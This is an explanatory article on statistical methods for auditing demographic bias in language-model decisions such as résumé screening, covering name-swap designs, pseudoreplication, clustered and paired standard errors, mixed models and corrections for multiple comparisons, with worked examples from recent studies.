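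Two names can't represent two ethnic groups, and the filenames appeared inside the prompt, where they may have had more influence than the name of an uploaded file. The more useful finding is that the filenames' effect varied between texts. Popov repeated the experiment on 90 AI-written texts and estimated how much of the effect was the same for every text. This shared part was about 63% of the variance for two of the judges but only 18% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. An auditor therefore has to test how names affect a judge's output on texts from her own audit, by giving the judge the same text under names from both groups. She can't measure the effect once and subtract it from her results.

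A better method is to hide the signal by replacing names and pronouns with neutral ones before the judge reads the text. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this. Models made fairer decisions when they were shown their own answer to a version of the prompt with the relevant details removed, although they sometimes overrode that answer. Hiding the signal doesn't work when it is part of the outcome. If a chatbot gives female users stories about girls, for example, removing the hero's gender would remove the difference under study.

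A judge that isn't told the group can still be less accurate for one group than for the other. Suppose 20% of a model's letters about group A are condescending, compared with 30% of those about group B. The judge detects 90% of the condescending letters about group A but only 60% of those about group B, perhaps because the condescension is subtler. It will flag 18% of the letters in each group (0.9 × 20% and 0.6 × 30%), and the 10-point gap will disappear. Only human labels for a sample from each group would reveal the problem, and the labelers shouldn't know the group either.

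The choice of judge can matter more than the wording of its instructions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judges rate the safety of 141 responses. Differences between the judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the estimated average score, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. This result doesn't carry over directly to a bias audit, because a judge that lowers both groups' scores by the same amount leaves the gap between them unchanged. The auditor needs to know whether the gap changes from one judge to another. Judges that agree may still share an error, and Messing notes that only outside evidence, such as human labels, can show whether a judge is correct.

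### When the summary changes with the name

Some companies have one model summarise a résumé and another assess the summary. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) studied this arrangement with 1,073 synthetic résumés, built from standard job descriptions and matched with real vacancies. Four models from 2024 wrote 982,656 summaries. Each résumé appeared under eight names, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes, and the models summarised each version twice at temperature 0. Each summary had to state facts from the résumé in its first three sentences and explain in the fourth how well the applicant suited the job.

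The researchers discarded summaries that broke the format or revealed a name. They lost between 4.03% and 4.10% of summaries in every group, so missing data are unlikely to explain much of any difference between groups. They also dropped all eight versions of a résumé if any one was missing. This keeps the groups balanced, but it removes cases in which a name affected whether the model followed its instructions.

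The facts stayed largely the same under every name, and average length and tone barely changed. The differences were in the fourth sentence of the summaries. The researchers used software to score how far it presented the applicant as someone who takes the initiative. In one summary by Llama for a chief executive's job, an applicant with an Asian woman's name had "the ability to direct staff", and the sentence scored 0.08 out of 1. When the same applicant had a Black man's name, the wording was "staff management" and the sentence scored 0.90. Large changes like this were rare. In the three open models, they occurred roughly 1.3 to 1.8 times as often when the name changed as when the same name was re-run. For GPT-4o mini, the two rates were nearly equal.

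To see whether such wording affected decisions, the researchers had two judges score applicants from 1 to 10 for fit with the job. The table covers summaries written by Gemma. The third column gives the share of résumés whose highest and lowest scores across the eight names differed by at least two points. The last column gives the share of name pairs that led to different decisions when the pass mark was 6.

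| Judge | What it read | Scores 2+ points apart | Different decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Résumé | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | Fourth sentence only | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | Full summary | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Fourth sentence only | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma | Full summary | 8.3% | 4.4% |

When GPT-4o mini read the résumés with names, it gave Black and Hispanic women an average of 5.66 and white men 5.50. When it read Gemma's full summaries, which left out the names, all eight averages were between 6.95 and 6.97. The small differences between groups had disappeared, but individual decisions still varied. They varied most when the judge read only the fourth sentence, which few companies would rely on. With the full summary, decisions were about as stable as with the résumé, except in the tenth of cases where the fourth sentence varied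 most. In those cases, GPT-4o mini's scores for the full summaries were at least two points apart 15.2% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the résumés.

### Is instability bias?

Nghiem and colleagues argue that these changes are harmful even though no group loses on average. They appeal to counterfactual fairness, the principle that a decision about a person should be the same as if they had belonged to another group. A standard audit of average scores would not detect such a violation.

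Whether the principle applies depends on why the decisions differ. If an applicant has the same chance of passing under every name, decisions will still differ from run to run. That is a poor way to choose employees, but the name doesn't cause the differences. If one name lowers the applicant's chance, an opposite effect on somebody else's résumé doesn't compensate for it. It makes sense to call such effects bias, even if the average gap between the groups is zero.

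The study contains both kinds of difference, but probably more of the random kind. The rates of different decisions in the table include chance variation, which the researchers did not subtract. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name greatly altered the fourth sentence, at least one re-run with the name unchanged also greatly altered it.

It is also unclear how much of the remainder is due to race. Large changes were less common between two names from the same racial group than between names from different groups, and the researchers infer that the demographic difference causes the effect. But they used one surname per racial group, so names from the same group differed only in the first name, while names from different groups differed in both first name and surname. Changing two words may disturb a model more than changing one. Changing both the first name and the surname within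 a racial group would test this.

As a safeguard, Nghiem and colleagues suggest re-running each résumé under the same name and sending the unstable cases to a person. They estimate that this would catch about three quarters of the high-risk cases without needing to know an applicant's group.

### Measuring the reasoning instead of the answer

A model can also give the same answer for both groups but reach it differently. Lai and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, November 2026) studied stereotypes in how models process a task rather than in their answers. One measure of processing is the number of tokens a model writes while reasoning. It resembles reaction time in the Implicit Association Test, which measures whether people sort words faster when the pairings fit a stereotype.

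*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an answer-based test, in which a model assigns each word on a list to one of two groups. The score is the share of stereotypical pairings in the first category of words, plus the share in the second, minus 1. If a model links 80% of career words with men and 70% of family words with women, it scores 0.5. A model with no leaning scores 0. By contrast, a token count could reveal a difference even when the instructions fix every pairing and the model gets them all right.

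Such a difference would show that the model takes more steps for some pairings, which may point to an association learned in training. It wouldn't show that anyone receives a worse decision. The difference could also arise because repeating a rare name in the reasoning uses more tokens than repeating a common one. An auditor would need to leave the names out of the token count and compare the result with the difference from swapping two names within the same group.

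Longer reasoning can still affect people if the company limits the length of a response, because the model may run out of space before it finishes its answer. Suppose this happens in 2% of cases for group A and 6% for group B. An auditor who deletes the unfinished answers as unreadable will miss this difference.

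## Estimating the group gap and its uncertainty

In the invented audit of a screening model, the auditor put each of ten names on each of 20 résumés and sent each of the 200 prompts 20 times. The model advanced 52% of applicants with group A names and 48% of those with group B names. The gap is 4 points however she analyses the data, but its standard error depends on what she counts as one independent observation. Depending on that choice, the same 4,000 answers can be strong evidence of a group difference or almost none.

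### One gap, two standard errors

If the auditor treats all 4,000 answers as independent, the standard error of the gap is 1.6 points. The gap is then about 2.5 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.01), and most readers would conclude that the model favours group A.

Now suppose she works out the rate for each name. The group A names score 46%, 48%, 51%, 55% and 60%, and the group B names score 40%, 45%, 49%, 52% and 54%. The averages are still 52% and 48%, but the two lists overlap heavily. Within each group, the rates have a standard deviation of 5.6 points. If the question is about the groups, she has only five observations of each, and the standard error of the gap is

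√(5.6²/5 + 5.6²/5) = 3.5 points

With so few names, the standard deviation is a rough estimate, so she uses the t distribution, which allows for this. The p-value is about 0.29, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 12 points. The data are compatible with a large preference for group A, no preference, or a preference for group B.

The first calculation is pseudoreplication, which means counting repeated measurements of the same thing as independent evidence. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, describes an extreme case in which a psychologist runs a prompt 1,000 times and analyses the answers as if they came from 1,000 people.

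Survey statisticians measure the damage with the design effect, which Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, give as

1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of answers per name and ρ is the correlation between answers for the same name. The design effect is the factor by which the true variance exceeds the one calculated as if all answers were independent. In the example, ρ is only about 0.01, but each name has 400 answers, so the design effect is about 5. The 4,000 answers therefore carry about as much information about the groups as 800 independent ones would.

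Even unlimited draws per name would reduce the standard error of the gap only from 3.5 to 3.2 points. With 400 answers per name, random sampling contributes a standard deviation of at most 2.5 points to each name's rate. The rest of the spread, about 5 points, comes from differences between the names.

### What more draws can buy

The same limit applies to base cases. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, derive the variance of an average over n cases with k draws each:

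(μ − μ² − σ²)/(nk) + σ²/n

In an audit, μ is the average probability of a yes and σ² is the variance of that probability between cases. A single draw from a case with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which averages μ − μ² − σ² over all the cases. Averaging nk draws divides this by nk, which gives the first term. The second term reflects the choice of cases and doesn't contain k, so only more cases can reduce it.

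Suppose an auditor estimates the selection rate for one group from 50 résumés, with μ = 0.5 and σ² = 0.15.

| Draws per résumé | Standard error of the selection rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 points |
| 2 | 6.3 points |
| 5 | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 5.7 points |
| Unlimited | 5.5 points |

Ten draws per résumé cost ten times as much as one but reduce the standard error by only a fifth. Spending the same money on 500 résumés with one draw each would reduce the standard error to 2.2 points.

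Repetition helps least when a model gets the same result every time on most cases. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times each. On average, a model got the same result on all five attempts for about 80% of the problems. For the typical model, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14%. They used a low temperature of 0.3, and repetition would probably help more at higher temperatures.

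### Pairing makes repetition more useful

When names from both groups appear on the same résumés, differences in quality between résumés mostly cancel out of the gap. What remains is the variation in the gap from résumé to résumé, plus the randomness of the draws. Adapted from Miller's formula for comparing two models on the same questions, the variance of the average gap is

[ω² + (v(A) + v(B))/k]/n

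where ω² is the variance of the true gap between résumés, and v(A) and v(B) are the average variances of a single draw under each group's names.

The next table uses the same 50 résumés and values of μ and σ² as before, and assumes that the true gap has a standard deviation of 10 points across résumés. It leaves out uncertainty from the choice of names.

| Draws per résumé and group | A different 50 résumés for each group | The same 50 résumés for both |
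|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 points | 6.5 points |
| 10 | 8.0 points | 2.4 points |
| Unlimited | 7.7 points | 1.4 points |

When the two groups have different résumés, repeated draws barely reduce the standard error, because it mostly reflects differences in quality between the two sets. When both groups have the same résumés, these differences cancel out and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the draws, so ten draws reduce the standard error by more than half. The advice to prefer new cases to repeated draws therefore applies less strongly to a paired audit than to an ordinary benchmark.

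An auditor can give the same résumé a name from each group, and this pairing removes differences between résumés from the comparison. Pairing can't remove differences between names in the same way, because each name belongs to only one group.

### Dividing a budget among names, résumés and draws

If each group has m names, and every name appears on all n résumés with k draws each, the variance of the gap is roughly

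2τ²/m + ω²/n + 2v/(mnk)

where τ² is the variance between names in the same group and v is the variance of a single draw. The formula assumes that a name has about the same effect on every résumé.

In the 4,000-answer example, τ is about 5 points and v is about 0.25, its highest possible value. If ω is 10 points, the names contribute 10 squared points of variance, the résumés 5 and the draws 2.5, which gives a standard error of 4.2 points. This is higher than the 3.5 points calculated from the names because it also accounts for the choice of résumés. The table shows other ways to use 4,000 answers.

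| Names per group | Résumés | Draws per name and résumé | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 400 | 1 | 3.6 points |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 3.2 points |
| 20 | 100 | 1 | 2.4 points |

The last design nearly halves the standard error without requiring more answers. It still produces 20 answers per résumé for each group, but each answer is for a different name. This averages out the randomness of the draws as well as sending the résumé 20 times under one name would, and it also reduces the uncertainty from the choice of names.

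An auditor can usually add names cheaply, but realistic résumés or patient descriptions may take an expert hours to write. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of draws per case when cases cost money. For a paired gap, it becomes

k = √[(v(A) + v(B)) × cost of a case / (ω² × cost of a pair of draws)]

With the figures from the table on pairing, ten pairs of draws per résumé are justified if adding a résumé costs as much as five pairs. For the scores in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, five runs per problem would be justified only if adding a problem cost over 70 times as much as a run.

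The auditor can estimate the variances in these formulas from a small pilot with two or three draws per prompt. With only one draw per prompt, she can't separate the randomness of the answers from differences between prompts.

An auditor shouldn't copy the number of draws from another study. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) first recommended fixed numbers of draws for audits of the brands that models recommend, but withdrew them after finding that they came from synthetic data. In the corrected analysis, one or two draws were enough to distinguish reliably between 250 different questions, but five were far too few to distinguish between five versions of one question. Żatuchin, whose company sells a product based on the method, now recommends using a pilot study to set the number.

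### Methods for calculating the uncertainty

In a paired-difference analysis, the auditor averages all the answers for each résumé within each group, then subtracts one group's average from the other's to get 20 gaps. The standard error is the standard deviation of these gaps divided by √20. With the figures above, it is 2.7 points, and the p-value is about 0.16. This standard error is a sound estimate of how the average gap would vary with new résumés under the same ten names, but it ignores the uncertainty from the choice of names. It also isn't valid if the résumés aren't independent, for instance if the auditor wrote five versions of each of four careers.

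When each résumé has one yes-or-no answer per group, the simplest choice is McNemar's test, which compares the number of flips in each direction. The test assumes that pairs are independent, so the p-value will usually be too small if several pairs come from the same résumé or repeat the same name.

Clustered standard errors allow for groups of related answers, such as those that share a name. For each name, the auditor adds up how far its answers lie from the group average. The name that scored 46% in a group averaging 52% fell short by 24 answers out of 400. If T is the total for each name and N is the number of answers in the group, the standard error of the group's rate is

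√(T₁² + T₂² + … + Tₘ²)/N

If the answers for a name are unrelated, their deviations mostly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If the deviations tend to go in the same direction, their totals are large and the standard error grows. Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error in one reading test where many questions share a passage. In the 4,000-answer example, the formula gives a standard error of 3.2 points for the gap, or 3.5 after a standard correction for having only five names per group.

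Clustering helps only if the auditor picks the right clusters. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Abadie and others showing that the choice depends on how researchers drew the sample and assigned the treatment. In a name audit, the name determines the group, so clustering only by résumé is not enough. Two-way clustering allows for both names and résumés.

A cluster bootstrap simulates repeating the audit with other names. The auditor draws five names at random from each group's list, allowing repeats. She keeps all the answers for each name drawn, calculates the gap, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of these gaps form a confidence interval. She can resample the résumés in the same way. The method works for medians and ratios, for which simple formulas may not exist, but it also needs plenty of clusters. With the example's five names per group, the interval would extend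 about 6 points on either side of the estimate, compared with 8 for the t distribution.

A permutation test calculates how often a gap at least this large would appear if the group labels were arbitrary. There are 252 ways to split the ten names into two sets of five. In 86 of them (34%), the averages differ by at least 4 points, so the p-value is 0.34. The auditor has to keep each name's answers together when she reassigns the names. If she shuffled the 4,000 answers individually, she would get a p-value near the misleading 0.01. The test also assumes that the names would be interchangeable if group made no difference, which is doubtful if, say, one list has much rarer names.

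### Mixed models

A mixed model handles names, résumés and draws in one equation:

score = overall average + group gap + effect of the name + effect of the résumé + random variation

The group gap is a fixed effect, a single number to estimate. The name and résumé effects are random effects, which the statistical model treats as samples from larger populations. It estimates how much these effects vary across names and across résumés, and includes that variation in the uncertainty of the gap. It can also handle missing answers, provided that whether an answer is missing doesn't depend on what it would have been.

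*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) used this approach with 60 Japanese-format résumés, 12 pairs of male and female names and five language models. Candidates with female names scored 0.162 points higher than those with male names on a scale from 1 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.121 to 0.203). The statistical model had random effects for the résumé, the language model and the name pair.

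The interval may be too narrow because the mixed model doesn't let the gap vary from one name pair to another. Its effect for each pair raises or lowers the scores of both names together, so it cancels out of the gap. But if one female name does unusually well, the gap for that pair will be larger. The researchers could have allowed the gap to vary between pairs, or included a separate effect for each name. For the same reason, the gap should also be able to vary between résumés.

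Hoffstedde and colleagues also report warnings that the software had estimated at least one source of variation as close to zero, which often means that the model is too complicated for the data. They note that this doesn't invalidate the estimate of the gap, but recommend caution. An auditor who gets such a warning can check whether a simpler method, such as a permutation test on the names, gives a similar answer.

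### How few names are too few?

All of these methods are less reliable when there are few names or cases. According to Didenko and colleagues, clustered standard errors tend to be too small with few clusters, and a common rule of thumb is to have about 50. With 11 to 20 clusters, a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 8% to 12%.

Permutation tests don't have this problem, but they show how little evidence a handful of names can provide. With two names per group, there are only six ways to assign the labels, and swapping the two groups' labels always gives a gap of the same size. Even if both group A names score far above both group B names, the two-sided p-value is 2/6, or 0.33. The smallest possible p-value is 0.10 with three names per group, 0.03 with four and 0.008 with five, so an auditor needs at least four names per group for this test to reach the usual 5% threshold.

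Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, also had this difficulty with base cases. Their first study tested four open models on six descriptions of patients in acute pain. They stated each patient's race and sex or signalled them with one of two names per group. They compared each version with the white male version of the same case, using the same random seed, and used a bootstrap that resampled whole cases. Even with this pairing, they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in decisions about opioids.

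In a second study, they added 50 cases written by clinicians. For 237 of the 238 comparisons on those cases, they could rule out a difference in rated pain of more than a quarter of a point on a 0–10 scale. This is much stronger evidence about new cases. The choice of names remains a weak point wherever names indicated the group, because two names per group are enough to show that names differ but not to measure reliably by how much.

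### When names or prompts can count as fixed

The auditor doesn't always need to allow for other names, résumés or wordings. If she is auditing one company and it sends every application to the model with the same instructions, she can treat the wording as fixed, since no other wording affects its applicants. She can also treat the applications as fixed if she tests all those the company received last month and her question is only about that month.

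Zhou and colleagues compared the correct confidence intervals with those from treating all the runs as independent. The independent-runs interval was about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems. It was also about twice as wide as necessary for measuring performance on the same 99 problems, because it counted lasting differences in difficulty between problems as random variation.

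In the 4,000-answer example, the p-value of 0.01 can therefore support a narrower claim, that this model favours these five names over the other five on these 20 résumés. That might be enough if the ten names belonged to real people who had complained. But an auditor who chose the names to represent groups will usually report a finding about the groups, and to do that she has to treat the names as a sample.

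Models are a harder case because nobody draws them at random from a population. An audit that covers only a few should report each one separately. Hoffstedde and colleagues included the model as a random effect, but five models can't show how much models in general vary. The results for each model are more informative, with the preference for female names strongest in GPT-4o and not statistically significant in Llama 3.3 70B.

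### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Gao and colleagues used a paired analysis to audit fourteen models. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and made up four pairs of applicants for each ad. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. Each model, run at temperature 0, saw one applicant at a time and answered yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

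GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of pairs. In 953 pairs it accepted only the applicant with the white name, and in 443 only the one with the Black name. The gap is the difference between these counts divided by the number of pairs:

(953 − 443)/24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

For McNemar's test, Gao and colleagues calculated

(|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c)

where b and c are the two counts. Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level, and here the result is about 186.

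The table shows seven of the fourteen models. A positive gap favours white names.

| Model | Year | Accepted overall | Only white name accepted | Only Black name accepted | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | 2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) |
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) |
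| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) |

The paired standard error of Gemma's 0.67-point gap is about 0.10 points, because Gemma gave different answers in only 547 pairs. If the researchers had treated the two sets of applicants as unrelated samples, the standard error would have been about 0.46 points and the gap would not have been significant.

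GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap in percentage points understates its preference because it accepted 91% of applicants. The difference between its two acceptance rates is about 0.26 in log-odds, compared with 0.12 for Llama 3.1 8B, so GPT-3.5 Turbo had the stronger preference even though Llama's gap in percentage points was larger.

Four pairs share each advertisement, so Gao and colleagues also used clustered standard errors and a bootstrap that resampled whole advertisements 2,000 times. These adjustments made little difference. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the bootstrap interval is almost the same as one that treats every pair as independent.

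Neither method accounts for variation between names, which recur across thousands of advertisements. Suppose there were 40 names for each race, and the true acceptance rates of names within a race had a standard deviation of 2 points. The choice of names alone would then add a standard error of 0.45 points, several times the standard error reported for Gemma. The gaps for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B would still be clearly distinguishable from zero, but Gemma's would not. The researchers could check this by clustering standard errors on names as well as advertisements.

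### Has the direction of bias reversed?

The estimates for all 13 newer models favoured Black names. The gap was significant at the 5% level for nine of them, although two of those nine would not remain significant after correction for the number of models tested. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the 12 other models tested, ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no clear preference.

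Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. They suggest that post-training first pushed models towards favouring minorities, then towards neutrality. But the study includes only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its 24,024 pairs give a precise estimate for that model, but they count as one observation of models from 2023, so generalising from them would be another case of pseudoreplication.

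Gaebler and colleagues' audit of teaching applications also casts doubt on the reversal, because GPT-3.5 favoured Black applicants and women. The task was different, and the model version may have been too. Still, if a model from the older generation can favour either group depending on the task, a change of task or version could be mistaken for a change between generations.

The evidence about recent models is stronger. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) covers six models and three decision tasks, including hiring. All 22 of the gender biases it detected favoured women, and all 21 of the racial or ethnic biases favoured minorities. Hoffstedde and colleagues also found a preference for women when testing in Japanese, with Japanese names and fictional Japanese employers. But Vohra and Ravikiran found no reliable racial or gender gap in five newer models.

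The direction of the gap also depends on the outcome measured. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were more likely to hire women and rated them as better qualified, but recommended paying them less than men with the same résumé. It is therefore reasonable to say that recent models favour women in many hiring decisions, but not in salary recommendations.

None of this shows that later training caused the preferences. A direct test would compare a model before and after that training on the same applications, as *Biases in the Blind Spot* suggests.

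### From two billion answers to 2,412 entities

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) dealt with pseudoreplication on a much larger scale in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*. They inserted the names of 984 politicians, 228 countries and 1,200 companies into about 1,000 sentences per task. The sentences were meant to contain enough information to determine the right answer whatever the name. With 16 models, three languages and four prompt formats, this produced 1.9 billion data points.

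For each sentence, the researchers measured how favourable the model's answer was with each name, then expressed it in standard deviations above or below the average for all names. They averaged these scores for each politician, country or company, and tested only the averages. They compared the same names under two conditions, such as English and Chinese prompts, with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works on paired scores. They compared different sets of names, such as male and female politicians, with the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether scores in one set tend to be higher. Both tests use the order of the scores, so a few extreme values can't dominate the result.

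Female politicians averaged 0.075 and male politicians −0.019. The study reports this gap as 0.99 standard deviations, which is a large effect by the usual conventions. But that figure is relative to the spread of the politicians' averages, which is very small because each average covers thousands of sentences. Relative to the spread of scores for single sentences, the gap is only about 0.09 standard deviations. Both figures are correct, but the second matters more to a company that uses a model to classify one statement at a time.

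Even after this averaging, the entities may not be independent. Politicians from the same party or country share a reputation, so 984 politicians provide less evidence than 984 unrelated people would. The 228 countries and territories are close to a complete list, so the uncertainty about them comes mainly from the choice of sentences and models. Because the male and female politicians are different real people, the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of gender.

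## Multiple comparisons, statistical power and null results

A standard error describes the uncertainty of one gap, but most audits estimate many. If an auditor compares seven groups with white men on three tasks, using five models and three wordings, she has 7 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 315 gaps to test. Even if no model treats any group differently, about 16 (5%) will have a p-value below 0.05. If she publishes only those 16, readers will see a list of apparent biases and be unable to tell that they arose by chance.

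With k independent tests and no real gaps, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

This is 40% for 10 tests, 64% for 20 and over 99% for 100.

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) shows how a few personas can lead to hundreds of tests. It compares models' results on a multiple-choice exam under personas of two sexes (one pair), four ethnicities (six pairs) and three types of migrant (three pairs). Comparing these ten pairs for four models and 18 subjects takes 720 tests. Only five differences were significant, although a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 36. This is probably because the study used McNemar's test, which gives few false alarms when few answers change, as in the simulations by Bellibatlu and colleagues.

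### Correcting a list of p-values

Suppose an audit tests eight gaps and gets the p-values below. The other columns give the limit that each p-value must not exceed under three common corrections.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
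| 4 | 0.024 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| 7 | 0.300 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| 8 | 0.700 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without a correction, six of the eight gaps are significant at the 0.05 level. The Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, and only the first gap passes. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of even one false finding, at 5% or less. The Holm correction gives the same guarantee but is less strict, and two gaps pass. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, and so on, stopping at the first failure.

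The Benjamini-Hochberg correction controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among all findings. The limit at rank i is 0.05 × i/8. The auditor finds the lowest row in the table where the p-value is within its limit, then accepts that row and every row above it. Here that is the fourth row, so the auditor accepts four gaps, including the third, whose p-value exceeds its own limit. The correction is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate when the tests are independent or have some kinds of positive correlation.

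An auditor who plans to accuse a company of discrimination over any single gap should control the family-wise error rate. If she is screening many gaps to decide which to investigate further, she can tolerate a few false ones and use the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which will miss fewer real gaps.

Strong results survive either correction. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) reports 368 demographic effects on models' responses to headlines. Of these, 281 were significant before correction, 276 after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction and 222 after the Holm correction. The study first clustered its standard errors by headline, which matters because neither correction fixes p-values that were too small to begin with.

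### Which tests belong together?

A family is the set of tests that share a correction, and its size can determine whether a difference is significant. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, two of the five significant differences remained significant after a Bonferroni correction with the pairs for sex, ethnicity and migrant type counted separately. A correction for all 720 tests would have required a p-value below 0.00007. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* corrects for the many words it tests within each comparison, but not across its nine domains and several models, so it treats patterns across domains as descriptive.

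A sensible family of tests contains every test that could have produced the audit's main claim. If the auditor would announce "this model discriminates" after finding a gap for any of eight groups, all eight tests belong together. If she tests five models for five companies, and each company cares only about its own model, each model can have its own family. Vohra and Ravikiran corrected their 36 planned contrasts as one family and reported five later extensions separately. The auditor has to define the family before she sees the results, because otherwise she could keep splitting it into smaller families until a result became significant.

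Correcting for multiple comparisons does not help if the test measures the wrong thing. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) examines how audits test for intersectional bias, where a model treats a combination of identities differently from what each identity would predict. Many audits flag a combination when it lies further from the average than either identity alone. Suppose a model rates women 3 points above average on anxiety and Muslims 4 points above average on depression. If these effects simply add up, a Muslim woman lies 5 points from the average (√(3² + 4²)), so these audits would flag the combination even though the separate effects fully predict it.

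In one study, researchers built 150 datasets with no interaction between identities and tested 738 combinations in each. The usual method flagged an average of 66 combinations per dataset. Their own method, which compares each combination with the sum of its separate effects, flagged an average of 0.09. Rounding the answers to a questionnaire scale raised the error rates of every method they tried. On real answers from 13 open models about invented Indian personas, their method flagged 3.0% of combinations.

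### Searching until a gap appears

An auditor can run many tests and report only one. If she tries 11 wordings on a model with no bias, and the results are independent, she has a 43% chance of finding at least one gap that is significant at the 5% level. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) points out that researchers may report selectively without realising it. An auditor who expects bias may see a null result as a sign that the prompt needs work, and stop revising as soon as a gap appears.

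Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, measured how easily changing the prompt and decoding settings can produce a false finding. They had models compare 100 people's food diaries for two consecutive days and say which day was lower in calories. The second day was lower about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of settings on 20 models, and counted a combination as a successful hack if a model picked the second day at least 53% of the time. About a quarter of the usable results passed. That threshold is lenient, since 100 coin tosses give 53 or more heads 31% of the time, but the experiment still shows that a false finding takes little effort.

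Reporting the worst of several models also exaggerates bias. If an auditor tests 14 unbiased models, and each gap has a standard error of 1 point, the largest gap against group B will average about 1.7 points. Picking the worst-treated of many groups exaggerates bias in the same way.

Exclusions are harder to judge because the reasons for them usually sound sensible. Suppose an auditor finds a gap with a p-value of 0.08, then notices that two résumés caused many refusals. She drops them, and the p-value falls to 0.04. She might have had good grounds, but she wouldn't have looked for any if the first result had been significant. She can at least report both results. In their audit of pain management, Young and Matthews repeated one analysis after excluding a patient with sickle cell disease, which Americans associate with race, and reached the same conclusions.

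When a result is near the significance threshold, the random numbers used in the analysis can determine whether it counts as significant. One of Young and Matthews' corrected p-values fell from 0.064 to 0.044 between two interim runs, although the data for that comparison hadn't changed, because the permutation test had drawn different random numbers. They then used 20 times as many permutations and fixed the random numbers for each comparison.

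A company that wants to look fair can also hide unfairness by choosing which attributes to test. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes this practice and treats it as a multiple-comparisons problem too.

### Why significant gaps tend to be too large

Selecting for significance also exaggerates the estimated gap. Suppose the true gap is 1 point and the standard error is also 1 point. An estimate is significant only if it is at least 1.96 points from zero, which is about twice the true gap. In this case, 17% of audits will produce a significant estimate, and these estimates will average about 2.5 points in size. If only those audits are published, the published gap will average about two and a half times the true one.

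Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani and Bastani, 2026) describes an extreme case outside AI auditing, in which a popular method for evaluating decision policies produced estimated gains of around 60% even when the true effect was zero.

### Plans, fresh prompts and full results

The most direct remedy is to write the plan first. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends specifying in advance the unit of analysis, the correction for multiple tests and the rule for when to stop collecting data. Thomas and colleagues add to this list the exact prompts, the decoding settings, the definition of a valid answer and how to handle invalid ones.

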